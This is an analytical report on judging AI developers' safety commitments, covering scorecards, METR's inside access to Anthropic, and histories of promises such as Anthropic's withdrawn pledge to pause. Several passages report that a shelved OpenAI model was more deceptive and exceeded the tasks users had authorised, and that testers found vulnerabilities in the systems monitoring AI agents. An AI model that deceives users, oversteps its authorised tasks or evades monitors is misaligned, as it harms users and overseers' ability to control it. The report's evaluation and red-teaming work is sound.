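Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower overall grade in 2026, three stayed the same, and only Meta improved. Some of the changes may be small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and would have kept it if one of the seven reviewers had graded it a step higher throughout. xAI and DeepSeek clearly did worse. A D starts at 1.0, so their averages must have fallen by at least 0.35 and 0.53. The new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades even if the companies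 had not changed.

The institute concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior". It found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, so outsiders could not rely on stated commitments to judge safety practice. It also reported that four leading developers had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause.

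The first finding is a judgement about a pattern rather than a measurement, and part of it concerns lobbying. A company that says it welcomes regulation and then opposes a safety bill is inconsistent, but it may still test its models carefully. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that leaders' general statements are unreliable than that their companies have broken specific promises.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute also organised, and another gives credit for answering the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, and the outside reviewers set the grades, but the institute chooses the questions and gathers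 the evidence. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Answering may have raised their grades by supplying favorable information that wasn't public, or more careful companies may have been more willing to answer.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

Developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and this promise is easier to track because an outsider only has to look for the document. In December 2025, METR's index listed Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) among the signatories without a framework. Both still had none at the Future of Life Institute's cut-off six months later.

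Mistral and Z.ai had therefore broken the same promise, but Mistral received an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai a D-. The institute explains that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own choices. Counting regulation may be a fair way to estimate how safe a company is, but it makes the grade a poor guide to whether the company keeps its promises.

Counting documents has the opposite weakness. xAI has published a framework, so it is included in METR's count. But the institute's reviewers gave the framework a D, partly because it has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold. A company could follow such a framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

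The stronger frameworks have similar gaps. The institute recommends that OpenAI stop allowing its leaders to override its internal safety advisory group, and it could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Some companies also updated their frameworks because American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so newer versions are weaker evidence of voluntary commitment than the first ones.

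### Why scorecards disagree

Meta met two thirds of the White House indicators and got a D+ from the Future of Life Institute. Its conduct may have changed in the 17 months between the two sets of evidence, but the results differ mainly because the scorecards measure different things.

| Scorecard | What a high score means | How a company could score well without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's index of frameworks | The company has published a framework | Publish a weak one |
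| Wang and colleagues | The company has published evidence that it did what it promised | Publish more about what it already does |
| Future of Life Institute | Reviewers think the company's practices are close to adequate | Give favourable survey answers that reviewers cannot check |

In the terms used for climate pledges, Wang and colleagues looked for an implementation gap. The institute's reviewers graded companies against what they think safety requires, so their grades also reflect an ambition gap. A company that made modest promises and kept them all would score well with Wang and colleagues but badly with the institute. A careful company that published little would score badly with both.

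The two scorecards' rankings are more alike than their scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the top three on both, with Meta behind them. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups relied heavily on public documents from the same companies. If the leading companies are mainly better at writing about safety, both scorecards would overrate them in the same way.

The most useful scorecard depends on the decision being made. A government deciding whether to accept another voluntary promise from a company needs to know how well the company kept its last one, and the White House study comes closest to measuring that. A hospital choosing a model cares more about how safe the company's practices are now than about what it promised in 2023.

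### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), would have the evaluators check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals.

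A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoning about the risks. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially.

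METR's team at Anthropic has six members, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove information from them.

METR described how this worked in practice when it published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redaction rules were as follows:

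- Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.
- METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.
- METR could also disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

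METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

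METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can see the estimate and its range, but they have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it.

### What inside access can settle

An evaluator with access can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public report on the risks of its models that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true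 speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Nobody could have discovered the omission from the public report, and a scorecard would have credited Anthropic just for publishing the figure.

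Access also lets evaluators check whether a company has interpreted its own thresholds fairly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that interprets its thresholds generously can avoid the duties its framework attaches to them without breaking its word.

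METR found some problems without employee-like access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report using some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey about how the model was used. METR judged that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

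METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A company can reach a correct conclusion through poor reasoning. This matters because the same reasoning may fail with a more capable model.

Testers with inside access can also try to defeat a safeguard. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, taking part. A public document could have shown only that the monitoring existed. These exercises come closest to the road tests that caught Volkswagen, because the testers examined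 what a system does under conditions its makers had not chosen.

### How far to trust the evaluators

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that some relationships of this kind would count as conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

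METR's published work is partial evidence against the charge that it lacks independence. It has publicly reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company miscounted a survey answer, and that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold earlier than the company reported. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left these out. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in both reviews, and readers who suspect bias will notice that these conclusions mattered most to the company.

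Access that a company grants voluntarily can influence an evaluator without any dishonesty. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several developers, METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies and that this had affected the project's design. For example, it had offered participants a "silent exit". METR also had to judge which redactions were important enough to mention, and some supporting details were removed from the report without a specific notice. A statement that no important evidence is missing therefore depends on METR's judgment of what is important.

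Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The nuclear operators' institute could pass a bad assessment to a regulator, which in one case shut down a plant. METR can publish a bad assessment, but Anthropic then decides how to respond and whether to let METR back in. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would look bad, so the announcement does put some of Anthropic's reputation at stake. It is also a more credible signal than another written promise, because a company hiding serious failures would risk more by giving six evaluators access to its internal tools. Anthropic's power to redact reduces that risk, but less than a veto would.

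Companies also have a legitimate worry about letting outsiders in, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place someone could steal them from. This limits how many evaluators a company can sensibly admit. METR, for example, had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

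Even an evaluator with full access cannot confirm or refute a claim that has no clear meaning. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". According to Cotra, there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies do not yet make standardised claims that an evaluator could cleanly confirm or refute. An evaluator inside Anthropic could quickly find out whether the company runs an insider threat programme. But the evaluator and the company could see all the same evidence and still disagree about whether Anthropic's safeguards against losing control of a future model are adequate.

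## Histories of particular AI safety promises

A history follows one promise from the day a company made it, so it can reveal that the company complied only because it had rewritten the promise first. A scorecard can miss this because it grades a company at one date, usually against the current wording of its promises.

### Comparing versions with conduct

An evaluator collects every dated version of a document and puts the clauses on the same subject side by side, along with a dated record of what the company did, such as when it released a model or introduced a safeguard. The evaluator then checks each act against both the text in force that day and the original text. For example, if BP produces 2.4 million barrels a day in 2030, it will meet its revised target but miss its original one.

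Companies' own lists of changes are helpful, but readers still need to compare the versions themselves. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the rewrite had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers and that Anthropic had not explained why.

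Histories are good evidence of what a company promised, when it changed the wording and what it knew by then. They are poor evidence of how often companies break their word, because people write about striking cases and rarely about a company that runs a test on schedule. A single case also cannot show what the company would have done if it had promised nothing. Writers usually have to infer motives from the timing and from the company's own explanation, which the company has an interest in making sound reasonable.

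### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

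Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was "unilaterally adopting". In a footnote to the policy's first version, Anthropic said it would not relax its safeguards merely because other companies' models were already dangerous, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a narrow escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the clause to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the American government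 to regulate in such cases. Version 2.0 still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | What it could do if rivals were careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause or delay if safeguards are not ready | Loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Loosen them if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
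| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Continue, and publish its reasons |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but "strongly consider" pausing in other situations | Continue, and publish its reasons |

Anthropic revised some smaller promises earlier. In 2023 it committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and when announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it said it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. Two months later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Version 2.2, then in force, described the next capability thresholds but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update", and Anthropic never published those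 details.

Anthropic had not violated the policy in force in May 2025, but it had kept about half of its 2023 promise. It could also argue that it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

Other revisions followed minor failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The revised policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Nobody outside the company would have known about the three-day delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

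### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of Anthropic's former promises are now in the second group.

| Subject | Before | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are not ready | Required only in two situations that depend on rivals |
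| Security against theft by governments | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Staff reports of violations | A channel for reporting them | Kept, with protection from retaliation |
| Overall assessment of risk | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
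| Future safety work | Broad standards, partly undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

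Neither of the two situations covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave such a race as its reason for the rewrite, so the new promise to delay does not apply to the case the company most expects. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would be dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve the decision, and the company must publish its analysis of the competition.

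Five weeks later, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it was one, because a company can pause without a policy that permits it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from those results that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

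Second, governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected that demonstrating dangerous capabilities would persuade other companies and governments to adopt safeguards, but the test results were too uncertain to make a strong case. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

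Williams and Freund report a further argument, that a company has an incentive to conclude that it has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause. Anthropic also says that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found such loose definitions harder to detect than an open withdrawal.

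There is good evidence for the first reason. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its newest model had not yet reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold.

Competition is a weaker reason for a change of mind, because Anthropic had already anticipated careless rivals in 2023, when it wrote that their conduct would not excuse its own. It also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones overtake it, had "not yet arisen". The general argument about collective action may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it at the time of the original promise.

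### GovAI's verdict and the critics' charge

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead.

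Williams and Freund argued that releasing a model in breach of the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a published report that admits a high risk and justifies the release will probably draw less. They were also concerned that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding comparable disclosure, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. If only regulation can solve the problem, they argued, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it was.

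Other critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees had contrasted the scaling policy with vague assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. The employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

In the post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to this kind of objection in advance. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

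The documents support him on the right to revise, which was in the first version, but less so on competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic extended it to ordinary careless rivals a year later. Anyone who relied on the original text had little warning that competition alone might end the promise. The employees' remarks are second-hand but consistent with what Anthropic told the British government.

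The dispute returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the withdrawn promise to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They write for the centre, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

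The signatures are evidence that the withdrawal damaged Anthropic's reputation among people who follow the subject. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Investors seem to have minded less, since the sale raised more than $81 billion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer defends pausing even as an ideal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He still argues for slowing down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

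### The threshold Anthropic reached nine months later

The promise may have been close to its first real test when Anthropic withdrew it. Under version 2.2, a model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic measured as two years of progress in one, would have required at least security against theft by governments. Version 3.0 kept that measure but moved the security requirement to the industry's list.

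On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the successor to this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The newsletter article lists a bot as co-author but quotes the filings directly. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

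Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to choose between pausing, reaching a level of security that it thought one company might not manage, and using its escape clause. It might also have had more time, because the old threshold applied to a particular model rather than to expectations. Anthropic had also revised the definition. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes or expects, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. It does not count a steady pace, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

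Anthropic's commitments at the threshold are now mostly to research and disclosure. It has to carry out ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development and search them for signs of sabotage, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results for outside review. It also has to check whether it has a clear lead, because its remaining promise to delay applies if it does. With several companies close together, it may never have the "clear evidence" of a lead that this promise requires.

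Anthropic has kept some of the newer promises so far. It published a Risk Report with version 3.0, and the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared within the promised six months. By April it had met two roadmap goals, one of which was only to launch some security research projects. A third, harder goal had a deadline of January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. It reported success in October 2026, based on its own comparison.

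Anthropic has loosened its disclosure rules in some ways and tightened them in others. Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance access to unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy, but it also requires Anthropic to tell the public when it has redacted something. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. As of 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

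### Changing a promise before it falls due

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never trained a model that its policy at the time prohibited. It changed the policy first, in public, through a procedure the policy allowed. Whether this differs from breaking a promise depends partly on what other people can still do about it. An announcement gives governments, employees and customers time to respond. If Anthropic had left the promise on its website but ignored it, they might have found out only after it released a dangerous model, or never.

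A company that gives early notice that it will drop a promise still keeps what it has already gained from it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Officials and other developers also used its framework as a template. People who relied on the promise to pause cannot undo their decisions, which is why contract law often treats a party as in breach once it announces that it will not perform. Unlike most contracts, though, Anthropic's policy let one side rewrite the terms.

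The reasons for the change also matter, and Anthropic's were mixed. The company largely learned only later that the tests were ambiguous, which is a good excuse. Yielding to competitive pressure was ordinary time inconsistency, and that pressure grew as the company had more to lose by stopping.

The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence against Anthropic's honesty than a concealed breach would have been. But it gives people almost as much reason not to rely on any promise that Anthropic can revise alone and that would require sacrifices to keep, including the new roadmap goals and conditional delays.

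### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new effort to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about half a dozen people who said OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything near 20%.

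OpenAI told a group of US senators in a reply that summer that its pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, rather than one team. It said it had promised at least 20% of its computing resources over several years.

The two descriptions differ in both size and scope. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 now, the original pledge comes to 20 units, while the later wording suggests 200. "Safety work" is also much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI, and could include filtering harmful requests to an ordinary chatbot. Even if OpenAI gave the original team too little computing power, it could still meet one reading of the pledge before the four years end in July 2027.

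Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether it kept the pledge, because it has not published how it divides its computing power. The former employees' reports are good evidence about the first ten months, though people who leave after losing an argument over resources may not be neutral. The pledge included a number, which made it sound checkable, but OpenAI had not said what would count toward that number or who would measure it.

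### Clauses about competitors

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The version of 15 April 2025 added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's framework had said that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them.

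OpenAI's clause is more useful to outsiders than a silent change of practice, because the company must announce when it uses the clause. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and a safeguard slightly stricter than a careless rival's may still be inadequate. If several companies adopt such clauses, each can relax its safeguards in response to the others, so one company with weak safeguards could lower the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic warned about this in a 2023 footnote.

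Such clauses can be used honestly. If a company would follow its rivals and says so, readers can give the promise less weight from the day it is published. But the experiments on admitting exceptions in advance suggest that the public may think less of a company for admitting them.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

In July 2023, Google accepted White House commitments that included publishing reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limits and safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later. The card was short, and governance researchers complained that it contained little about the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google answered that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish fuller documentation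 when the model became generally available.

That August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google denied it. The commitments set no deadline for a report, so the charge depends on whether an "experimental" model that the public can already use counts as released. If it does not, a company can postpone any report by calling its model experimental. The delay is weak evidence that Google had skipped the tests, and better evidence that it did not hold up a launch to publish the results.

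xAI had set itself a date. It published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said that it would release a revised version within three months. The tenth of May passed without any acknowledgement on its official channels. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

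xAI's case is the easiest of these to judge because the company had said what it would publish and by when. It is also among the least serious, since a weak framework published on time would have protected nobody. An evaluator who cared only about clear breaches would rank xAI's missed deadline above OpenAI's treatment of its safety team, which probably mattered more.

### Reversals on military use

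Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. On 10 January it removed the phrase and kept a broader ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work, such as defending software against attack, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on drone defences, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

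In 2018, after its staff protested over a Pentagon project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives argued in a post that day that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

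Neither company is known to have broken its ban while it was in force. Both changed the text shortly before, or while, the work it excluded was becoming more attractive. Many people also changed their minds about military technology after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the companies acted out of commercial interest or sincerely reconsidered. They differed more in how they told people. Google published a post defending its new approach, while OpenAI's change became widely known only when journalists compared the old page with the new one.

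A company can reverse its policy on military use without reversing its position on safety. Someone who thinks democracies need better drone defences may see the new policies as an improvement. But anyone who joined or supported either company because of the old rule learned that the company would keep it only until it preferred a different one.

### Promises kept at a cost

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter set it had promised for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it followed its policy of treating a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and tighter security for the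 model's weights. Anthropic had estimated that the security standard would occupy 5–10% of its employees.

The test results were unclear enough that Anthropic could have declared the model safe, and outsiders would have struggled to contradict it. Keeping a promise under those conditions is good evidence that the company took it seriously. The one blemish is that on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that misuse by many users was a likelier danger than theft by a few employees. That may be right, but the timing suggests that full compliance with the earlier standard was in doubt.

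The episode suggests that a written promise can speed up work inside a company. Anthropic says the safeguards were built because the policy made them a condition of launch. Anthropic later described the cost as reasonable, so the episode does not show that the company would have accepted a much larger one.

The second case took place in the same week as version 3.0. The US Defense Department, which used Anthropic's models under a contract worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department maintained that it intended to do neither, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. On 26 February 2026, a day before the deadline, Amodei publicly refused to give up the exceptions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies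 to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, which threatened its business with other contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The refusal was evidence that Anthropic cared about the two limits, since a company that did not would have found it easier to sign. Its net cost is harder to estimate. The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, and within days of the refusal the company's Claude app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic could not have counted on that, and the supply-chain label might have cost it far more than losing the contract.

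Within three days, Anthropic had withdrawn one prominent promise and accepted punishment from its government rather than abandon another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits it with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and finds other parts of its conduct deeply disappointing. A single rating of Anthropic's trustworthiness would average the two decisions and fail to predict either. An outsider could have seen beforehand how the promises differed. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms whatever its rivals did, and it lost one customer and some political goodwill by refusing. It might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for long.

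The third case is OpenAI, which abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

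Holding back a finished model wastes some of the money spent training it and gives competitors time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks. The decision to hold back the earlier model shows that poor results can stop a launch at OpenAI, which no published framework could have shown by itself. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions is a bad product. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

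## What regulators and courts can establish

Most outside evaluators work with whatever an institution publishes or agrees to show them. Regulators and courts can order the institution to hand over emails, test results and meeting minutes, and can punish it for refusing or lying. They can do this only where a law applies, and no general law obliges an institution to keep its voluntary promises.

### How a voluntary statement can create liability

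Laws against misleading the public cover what companies say about themselves, even on subjects they had no duty to address. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

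Suppose the paint manufacturer's website says that every shift filters its rinse water, but the night crews open the bypass valve. The website's statement about present conduct is false, and a regulator could act on it even if no law required the filters. The claim that the company cares about the river is too vague for most courts to call false. The promise to halve discharge by 2030 is harder to classify, because missing the target does not show that the promise was misleading. A regulator would usually have to prove that the managers never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for thinking they could.

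A legislature can avoid these difficulties by requiring companies to publish a policy and follow it. The regulator then has to prove only that the company didn't follow its policy, whether or not anybody read it. But if the company writes the policy, it can make compliance easy by promising little.

### Evidence from inside a company

In 2021 Desiree Fixler, a former head of sustainability at the German fund manager DWS, said the firm had exaggerated how much it considered environmental and social factors when choosing investments. Clients could not have checked her claim from the firm's published reports. German investigators searched DWS's offices in May 2022, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran its own investigation.

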